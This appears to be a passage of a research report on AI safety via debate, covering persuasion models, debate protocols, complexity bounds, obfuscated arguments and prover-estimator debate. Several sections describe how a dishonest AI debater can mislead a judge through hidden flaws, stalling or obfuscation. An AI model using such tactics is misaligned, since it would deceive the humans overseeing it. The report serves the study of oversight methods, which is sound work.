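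People may understand this intuitively. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to reply with one city where it got better. Half of 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, though its closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the question. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. These were small classroom surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein wanted more research before relying on them.

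The best rule is also hard to put into words, and simpler versions can be worse than having no refuter. One simple version requires the refuter to answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. It leads to seven mistakes, while hearing a single speaker, who has to name two cities from the same group, leads to only four.

The listener can decide all 32 cases correctly by checking at most one fact, if a debater may make a claim without proving it. One debater lists three facts as favourable, and the refuter wins by showing that one of them is not. A debater who has three favourable facts lists those, and the refuter has no reply. A debater with two or fewer has to include an unfavourable one, and the refuter points to it. This is the "step 637" arrangement from the 1,000-step plan, in which the debater making the claim commits to the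 whole argument and the refuter picks which part to check.

The refuter's contribution is easier to see in a model without a refuter. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), a single speaker makes a request, and the listener can check one fact before deciding. For example, an employer wants to hire an applicant who did well in both of two earlier jobs, but has time to phone only one of the previous employers. If the employer phones the first, an applicant who did well only there can tell the same story as one who did well in both. Glazer and Rubinstein compare three applicants, one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. They prove that, under any rule, the employer's chances of a wrong decision about each of the three add up to at least 1.

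Checking at random limits how often the judge is wrong. Suppose there are two facts and a fraction *δ* of speakers deserve a yes. A judge who refuses everybody is wrong with probability *δ*. A judge who checks one of the two facts at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − *δ*)/2, because an undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one fact and the check finds the lie at least half the time. A judge who uses the better policy for the given *δ* is therefore wrong at most a third of the time.

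In another of their examples there are three facts, and the request is justified if at least two are true. The speaker names two, and the listener checks one of them at random. Eight combinations of true and false facts are equally likely. In the three combinations with only one true fact, the listener wrongly accepts the request half the time, for an average of 1.5 mistakes across the eight. The best rule without randomness makes two. A refuter who knows the facts and chooses which of the two to check would reduce the mistakes to zero, by the same reasoning as with the list of three, and the listener would still check only one fact.

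### The 2018 debate protocol

Irving and colleagues extended this kind of contest to arguments of any length. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. The debates train the systems to give answers that survive debate, and after training, people can use those answers without holding a debate.

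"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska, and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might feel quite sure and be wrong. The debate should therefore stop when one debater gives up because they have nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

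The judge hears nothing about beaches or about any third destination. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses, so the debate follows a single path down the tree of possible arguments, like one game of chess. The judge therefore sees only one of the millions of possible endings that the refuter's case may have to cover. That ending is good evidence about the others only if both debaters argued well, since a claimant with a sound plan can lose by choosing a poor defence.

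Irving and colleagues reject the competitive debate rule that debaters must answer every argument. In their protocol, a debater loses if the opponent exposes one flaw, and the opponent can ignore the debater's other arguments. Otherwise the debate would have to follow every branch. They worry that judges will find their rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one misleading point, and the opponent exposes the misleading one, the judge may go on believing the other. Losing on a single flaw also fits poorly when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only overstatements.

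"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Given six random pixels from the written strokes, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one side argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three such pixels each. The honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

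The liar had to name the false digit in advance. When the liar could instead win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest side's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Making the claimant commit to one claim therefore helped the honest side considerably. Most of the lies that still worked passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. The best evidence against an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest side could not show one.

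This is an encouraging sign that a few well-chosen facts can help a judge a lot, but the conditions favored the debaters. Before each move, they could simulate 10,000 continuations and test them on the actual judge, and they couldn't lie about a pixel.

### Halving a dispute

The debaters can often split a long argument into short pieces when it doesn't split by itself. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is how many primes there are below some large number, and the judge has time to test only one number for primality.

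The claimant states the total and also the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and the refuter says which. The claimant then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. Suppose the claimant says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could go like this:

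| Disputed range | Claimed number of primes | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The claimant must now defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the claimant loses. Dividing the false count differently would have led to a different number, but at least one part would still have been too high. If the original total had been right, a claimant who answered truthfully at every step would have given the refuter no false statement to attack.

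Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and 20 are enough for a million. Doubling the range adds one round. For all the numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the judge needs 200 rounds of addition and one primality test, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The refuter has a much bigger job, because choosing the false half requires knowing the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes close to the square root of the range's size in steps, which here is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. That is too many to carry out, although the judge's part remains trivial. A refuter who knows that the total is false but not where the error lies can only guess. If the claimant hides the whole error in one half each time, a guessing refuter will choose the false half 20 times in a row in about one in a million debates. Édouard Lucas had similar partial knowledge of 2⁶⁷ − 1, which he knew was composite without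 knowing its factors.

The same method works for a long simulation. The claimant gives the state at the end and in the middle, the refuter says which half contains an error, and after enough halvings the judge checks a single step. But this fails if the simulation involves chance. A dishonest claimant can pick the random events so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is very improbable. The refuter then has no single wrong step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

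To study how far such methods can go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Without help, this judge can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. One adviser who supplies a witness extends this to the class NP. A second adviser who may answer the first extends it further, because the first must now say something that holds up against every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every question in the class PSPACE.

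PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the question's size, even if the running time grows exponentially. One such question is which player wins a board game with a limited number of turns. The two debaters settle it by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and read the final score. If both debaters play perfectly, a beginner can therefore give the right verdict on a position that no grandmaster could work out. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and do not expect real AI systems to play perfectly on all such questions.

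### Reading 23 bits

Even when a judge needs only polynomial time, the debate may be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it the judge has to read. They define the *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

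They start with questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit here is a network of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and gives out one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. The method is *cross-examination*. Say the claimant maintains that the circuit's final output is 0, and the refuter that it is 1. The claimant writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. The refuter then names one gate. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, and then looks up three more bits, namely the gate's two inputs and the output the claimant gave for it. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, the refuter wins. The refuter also wins by naming the final gate if the claimant wrote 1 there. In every other case the claimant wins.

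A claimant who is right can write down the true values, and every gate will follow correctly from its inputs. If the claimant is wrong, the true output is 1, and computing every gate correctly would produce it. So the claimant must either write 1 at the end, which concedes the case, or get at least one gate wrong. Misstating the original input doesn't help, because the judge can read it directly.

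For a million gates, 20 bits are enough to name any one of them, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads those 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check it, for a total of 23. For a billion gates, the total is 33. The check always takes three bits, so nearly all of the reading is spent finding out where to look.

Without cross-examination, the two sides could trace a single path down through the circuit, much as in the halving debate. When the claimant says an AND gate outputs 0, the claimant must point to an input that is 0. When the refuter says an OR gate outputs 1, the refuter must point to an input that is 1. The judge follows them down to one bit of the original question, reading one more bit than the circuit has layers. For a million gates in a thousand layers, that is 1,001 bits. With cross-examination the judge reads far less, but the claimant has to write out a million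 values.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 that had already added cross-examination to AI debate. It was meant to stop a debater from using a vague term and choosing its meaning only after hearing the reply.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues extends beyond single circuits to every question that a debate can settle efficiently. For any such question, there is a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate, and then the claimant writes out the whole computation by which the judge would have reached a verdict. The refuter names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

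The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^*ℓ* different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which requires reading at least log₂(*n*) bits. Random choices would lower this minimum by about three bits at most, even if the judge were allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

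For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits, however hard the problem is. That figure is the minimum. If the judge's own computation needed *n*² gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, their proof would give 43 bits. The difference hardly matters in practice, because 43 bits is still very little to read.

The result assumes all-powerful debaters, so its count leaves out the work the refuter does to find an error. With a million gates this omission doesn't matter, because the refuter can recompute every gate and compare in well under a second. But the theorem also covers questions whose answers would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. For those questions, the 23 or 43 bits describe a judge waiting for a message that no real refuter could send. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited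 computing power among their open problems.

The number of bits a judge reads is also a poor measure of the time a person needs. Checking that 1 AND 0 gives 0 requires no understanding, but checking one inference in a legal argument may take an afternoon, and someone has to break the argument into such inferences first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their bound as strong theoretical support for debate, and it does show that the amount a judge reads need not grow much as questions get harder. Experiments are needed to find out whether human judges can work with arguments broken into separate inferences.

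### Running out the clock

A dishonest debater may sometimes succeed just by prolonging the argument until the judge has to stop. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a model where the world is a long list of facts. The debaters take turns revealing facts and cannot lie. The judge hears only *N* facts from each side, then estimates the answer from them.

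If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, the honest side can reveal them all. With *N* + 1 relevant facts, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. Suppose a plan works only if ten things are true, and all ten are. The judge starts out thinking each is as likely to be true as false. With five turns, the honest claimant establishes five of them, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge is still unsure of the other five and gives the plan a 1 in 32 chance of working, so the opponent wins without having said anything against it.

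Much of the problem comes from how the judge reasons. The judge in this model treats the facts as if somebody had picked them at random, and infers nothing from the opponent's failure to name anything false. Under the rule with the list of three facts, the claimant would say that all ten things are true, and the opponent would have to name an exception. Since there is none, the claimant, who is right, would win in one exchange.

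Stalling is the more active version. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which there is an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely solution to it, and both turn out to be real. In the holiday debate, these are the late passport and the expedited service. Before anyone mentions either, they cancel out and the judge's estimate is correct. When the dishonest side reveals the problem, the estimate falls sharply, and the honest side has to spend a turn on the solution. The dishonest side can then reveal another problem. Answering a single objection may also take several facts. Suppose each side has ten turns, the honest side needs six to make its case, and every objection takes three turns to answer. Two objections leave the honest side with four turns, which is too few. The judge then "runs out of patience", as Kovařík and Carey put it, and goes with a first impression that may be wrong.

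Irving and colleagues' protocol partly blocks this, since a debater who moves to a second, unrelated objection has changed the line of argument and loses. Kovařík and Carey also expect debates to go faster when debaters can make broad claims and then have to stand by them. The honest side could answer an objection by saying that everything needed to meet it is in place and challenging the other side to name what is missing. Their example is therefore most serious for a judge who insists on hearing every fact separately. It remains a problem when the answer to an objection doesn't break into parts that the judge can check one at a time.

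They suggest a simple test for trouble: repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. If this changes the result much, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. In one of their examples, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of facts are true, so each new fact flips it. If the judge starts out thinking each fact is probably false, the judge will be very confident after every turn and change sides at the next one, so whoever speaks last wins. Irving and colleagues similarly propose asking the judge for an opinion after each statement to see whether it settles.

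The judge could also be allowed to declare the question undecidable in the time available. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 moves about a game that the losing player can prolong. A debater who claims that 100 moves are too few to settle it has to prove this by playing for delay while the other plays to win quickly. If the game ends in time, the claim fails. Professional games of Go rarely go past 400 moves, but researchers have constructed artificial ones with more than 10⁴⁷. The danger is that claiming there is too little time could become the best strategy for every question. The decision would then depend on the burden of proof again, and whichever debater had it would lose.

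*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) addresses a debate that might otherwise never end. The judge has a small memory that doesn't grow with the input. The two sides argue about a computation that moves several pointers along the input. At every step, the claimant reports what each pointer reads, but the judge can follow only one pointer, which it picks secretly with a few coin tosses. If the claimant misreports a pointer the judge isn't following, the computation goes wrong and may run forever. Earlier protocols could not make the risk of failure arbitrarily small if an endless debate counted as a failure.

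Gezer's solution is to let the refuter concede a round as soon as the claimant misreports a pointer. If the judge was following that pointer, the judge has seen the lie and the claimant loses the whole debate. If not, a new round begins and the judge picks a pointer again. With ten pointers, the judge has a better than 1 in 20 chance of catching the lie in each round, so 90 rounds bring the chance of missing every lie below 1%. A dishonest claimant can't get through a round by reporting truthfully either, because the refuter can then steer the true computation to a result that goes against the claim. This requires the refuter to recognise the first false report immediately and to know how to win if there isn't one, and Gezer assumes a refuter with unlimited computing power.

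## Flaws that neither side can locate

The protocols in the last section assume that the refuter can find an error whenever there is one, but real debaters have limited time and computing power. If the claimant can build an argument whose error is too hard for anyone to find, the refuter may be sure that the conclusion is false and still have nothing to show the judge.

### Physics debates

The problem came up when researchers tested debate with people in all the roles (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, 2020). The debaters argued about physics questions that were too hard for the judges. To ensure this, the researchers accepted only judges who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. They kept changing the rules to block dishonest tactics. For example, to prevent evasion, they required debaters to commit to a set of claims,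 and the debate continued on one of them.

One tactic still worked after all the changes. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying, including questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

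Their recipe starts from an answer that may or may not be true. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and it has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost any conclusion follows.

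A version in formal logic shows how the flaw becomes hard to locate. Let *F* be the false conclusion. The claimant chooses a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything.

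To support either assertion, *S*, the claimant chooses another even-odds statement *P* and asserts both "*P* implies *S*" and "(*P* implies *S*) implies *S*". If *S* is true, both are true. If *S* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether *P* is true.

After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. This is nearly the 1,000-step plan from the start of the report, except that even the person who wrote the argument doesn't know which step is wrong. To find it, the refuter would have to settle ten statements that the claimant chose because neither side could tell whether they were true. Making the argument is much easier, because the debate follows a single path and the claimant has to produce only ten pairs of assertions.

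### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. When they wrote, no one was close to being able to factor it. But a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, much as Lucas did for 2⁶⁷ − 1.

The debate is over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater says that it does, because a test identifies it as composite. To show that the test is reliable, the honest debater claims that a particular lemma is true and implies that the test is never wrong when it calls a number composite.

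The dishonest debater says that there are no factors. They pick a number *X* and claim that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that the two claims seem about equally likely.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably pick the false one could do so each time the range was halved, and would eventually find a factor of RSA-2048. An honest debater who guesses will nearly always end up in a range without a factor, because it takes about a thousand halvings to reach a single number and the chance of guessing correctly every time is around 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

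The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the other side's proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but they don't know which. If the judge checks a single step at the end of each argument, the honest debater's step is always correct and the dishonest debater's is *almost* always correct. A judge who sees only one debate can't tell the two debaters apart this way.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments are so different in kind. The honest debater might convince the judge that errors in a proof about primality testing are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. The opponent's failure to find an error in the proof would then count as evidence, unlike the failure to find a factor. They saw no such clue in the physics arguments. They also point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

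### Why honest arguments suffer too

An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a dishonest refuter who says there must be a flaw somewhere has a reasonable point, even when the argument is sound. For a 90% chance that all the steps are right, each would have to be about 99.99% reliable.

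Two of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew out already had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written down. The debaters often disagreed very little about the individual claims at the end of a branch. At most, one side was nearly 100% confident in a claim and the other was 96% confident. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on these claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

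A refuter's failure to name a false step counts in the claimant's favour only if the refuter would probably have found one if there were one. Suppose the judge starts out thinking an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If the refuter would find a flaw nine times out of ten, finding nothing raises the chance that the argument is sound to 91%. If the refuter would find it one time in a thousand, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%. The judge therefore needs to know how easy a flaw in this argument would be to find. The debaters may have a good idea from experience but be unable to explain it to a layperson.

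Barnes and Christiano considered two signs of an obfuscated argument, and neither is reliable. The first is that the argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge. The second is that the argument is long and fragile, but many honest arguments are too.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may say that one approach feels as if it will get messy and another feels cleaner. That judgement may be good, but it doesn't break down into steps a layperson can check.

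The evidence that obfuscated arguments are common is still fairly weak. It comes from one group's work on a small set of physics questions. When a reader asked, the group said it hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

If the problem is general, it greatly reduces what debate can do. Debate with cross-examination can in principle settle questions whose proofs are exponentially long if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only answers to problems in the complexity class MA. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins and is occasionally wrong, so somebody has to be able to write down the whole proof.

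### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to accept this limit and require a full written argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of work. In the simplest protocol, which resembles cross-examination, the judge checks a single step of the written argument.

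The protocols are *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs much less. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and verified that version with the proof-checking program Lean.

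This defeats the RSA argument, because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors. The honest debater only has to write out one run of the primality test.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having a person read the whole contract to produce one piece of training feedback would be far too expensive. With their protocol, the person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

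The burden falls instead on the claimant, who has to spell everything out in advance. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism. Often nobody can do that. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident about many things for which they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step in a reasonable time.

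### Making the claimant find the error

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol that doesn't require the full argument or require the refuter to find the flaw. The claimant, or prover, again breaks the claim into subclaims. The refuter, or estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The claimant then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong.

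Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version of the rules. In each round:

1. The claimant breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The refuter assigns a probability to every combination of true and false answers, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
3. The claimant picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the refuter's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

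The claimant gains points for predicting the direction of an error correctly and loses points for predicting it wrongly. The refuter's score is the opposite. Until the last round, an error is a mismatch between the refuter's probability for a claim and the probabilities the refuter then gives for its parts. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, which settles whether the refuter's estimate was too high or too low. The claimant also gets a small initial score, which is larger the more the refuter's opening estimate agrees with the claimant's answer.

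Suppose exactly one of the claimant's ten subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. In the older protocols, the refuter would have to pick the false one and succeed one time in ten. Now the refuter can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent because the refuter's position is that exactly one of the ten is false.

If the next round is the last, the claimant might pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. The claimant gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is zero, so the claimant gets nothing from hiding the flaw. The refuter can honestly say "I know it's wrong, but I don't know where" without losing the debate.

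#### What the refuter needs to know

The guarantee that a dishonest claimant can't profit is called *soundness*. The proof shows that the refuter can always give probabilities that the claimant can't distinguish from the truth, on average over many questions. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever the claimant can tell these probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove that difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such differences remain.

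Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. They prove only that a good strategy of manageable size exists, and hope that training will find it.

Whether the refuter's work is "manageable" also depends heavily on the number of subclaims per round, *q*. The bound on that work contains a factor of 8 to the power *q*, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

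The two sides also need similar knowledge. In the discussion of the 2025 post, a reader asked what happens if the claimant knows where the flaw is and the refuter doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes both sides have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger claimant could make arguments that the refuter can't defend against.

#### When an honest claimant wins

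The other guarantee, *completeness*, is that an honest claimant can win. Suppose the claimant is right and the refuter gives the main claim a low probability. The claimant always continues with the subclaim where the refuter's estimate is furthest from the truth. If the refuter keeps giving wrong estimates, the judge exposes this at the end. If the refuter switches to accurate estimates partway through, the new estimates don't match the earlier one. The stakes rise in every round, so the claimant's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

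This works only if a big error about the main claim requires fairly big errors about its parts. Consider a true argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. The refuter can give the conclusion a 0% chance and each step a 99.9% chance, as if exactly one step were false. The honest claimant knows that every step is true, but the refuter's estimate for any step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the claimant gains almost nothing by picking it. A dishonest refuter can therefore defeat a sound argument with the same estimates that protect an honest refuter against an obfuscated one.

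Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*. Then the argument is *ρ*-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho \, \varepsilon$$

for every *ε* and however the changes are related to each other. A small *ρ* means that the conclusion can survive some mistakes. If two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the claim is that a majority do, a critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the result, so *ρ* is 4. By the same method, we can calculate *ρ* for other arguments:

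| Argument | Parts that must be wrong to overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps must hold | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| All 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 50 of 99 | 2.0 |

The designers set the largest *ρ* they will allow. A limit of 1,000 would admit the 1,000-step argument, but it would make the reward for honesty so small that training would need as many debates as if the refuter had picked steps at random.

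#### An error in the first proof

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they coauthored the corrected version of July 2026. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to the other subclaims, while the corrected definition limits changes in its overall probability.

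A subclaim's overall chance of being true can be very different from its chance given that the earlier subclaims are true. In the example with ten subclaims, the refuter gives each one a 90% chance overall. But given that the first nine are true, the refuter gives the tenth a chance of zero, because one of the ten has to be false.

### Which true arguments lose

The protocol rejects a true argument if every way the claimant can find to break it down is unstable. According to Barnes, this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The protocol also rejects a claim that rests on a narrow majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses for the sake of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one.

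The claimant needs only one stable breakdown, even if many others are unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that one exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The claimant can then rely on majority votes, a method John von Neumann used for correcting errors. But the judge needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent, unlike, for example, three newspaper reports based on the same press release. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest letting a program such as Lean check the proofs and using debate only for vaguer claims.

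A newer protocol, proposed by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, makes the refuter's job simpler. The claimant breaks the claim into parts and says which are true. If the refuter objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on single parts, the claimant loses. Otherwise the refuter picks a part at random, using odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

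Suppose the claimant says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers the claimant listed as favourable do not support it. A refuter who knows nothing about the papers can pick one from that list at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mistake. If the claimant says that 50 of 99 papers agree, the chance may be only 1 in 50, and the refuter can object.

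With three levels of this kind, the refuter catches a false claim in, on average, at least one in every 4³ = 64 debates, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level would take 99³ = 970,299 checks.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each question and not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that it can't accept fragile arguments with fewer human judgements. If the sensitivity is *ρ* at each of *d* levels, any protocol needs on the order of *ρᵈ* human judgements to find the flaw. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that a protocol can query but not look inside. To need fewer judgements, a protocol would have to go beyond black-box queries, perhaps by using what the refuter knows.

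The judge may not need a refuter if an argument's result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers it relies on were wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct protocols with a single AI system for computations of this kind. The judge can spot-check a few of the answers, and the system proves the rest of the calculation mathematically. Chen et al. suggest making questions robust by rewording them or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Other researchers had already proved that no such protocol works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all.

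These methods can handle only arguments where even random checks have a good chance of finding a mistake. Having someone point out the wrong step helps most when a single error ruins the whole plan, but in that case the error may be one that nobody can find.

### Barnes's reply and Pfau's answer

Beth Barnes, commenting on the 2025 post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it, though the July 2026 version kept it.

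Barnes saw two other grounds for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because her recipe doesn't work for every claim or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that recognises when the debaters would have been able to find a flaw if there were one. It could then accept long, fragile arguments that the debaters understand well, such as the proof that the primality test works.

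Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, though the result should still be new to most people who know about the problem. Or Barnes might think that a proof that a good refuter exists is too little evidence that anyone can train one.

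Pfau also argued that models already tend to carry over what they learn from checkable tasks to vaguer ones. In his view, the practical question is how many resources it takes to make this more reliable through debate. To find out how often stable arguments exist, he proposed debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters see the proof and the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the debate would be about what makes a proof natural.

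Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. *Debate update* had asked how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can always stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. She said the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in that post.

Barnes is right about those examples, and the work of Li and colleagues makes a solution look even harder. But the protocol does better than a judge who ignores every long argument, because it accepts long arguments that have enough independent support. Its value depends on how many important questions have such arguments, and neither Barnes nor Pfau had data on that.

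### A first attempt at training

Even where stable arguments exist, the debaters have to learn to play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that very little earlier work analyses learning in debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The claimant and refuter both started as copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

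The refuter learned after every batch of debates from the gap between its probabilities and the judge's answers. The claimant learned only after every fifth batch, to give the refuter time to adapt. In theory, the refuter's estimates should have become accurate, and the claimant should have learned to give honest, stable arguments.

The refuter's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The claimant's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The refuter put the probability of each near 50%, even though it had the passage in front of it.

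In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the models settled into strategies that exploit the refuter's weaknesses or that convey no information. The results fit the second description much better, since a claimant that barely changed can't have learned to exploit the refuter. Guan and Hou also attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, not merely to the models' small size. That is possible, but these models couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, and the judge's answers were noisy.

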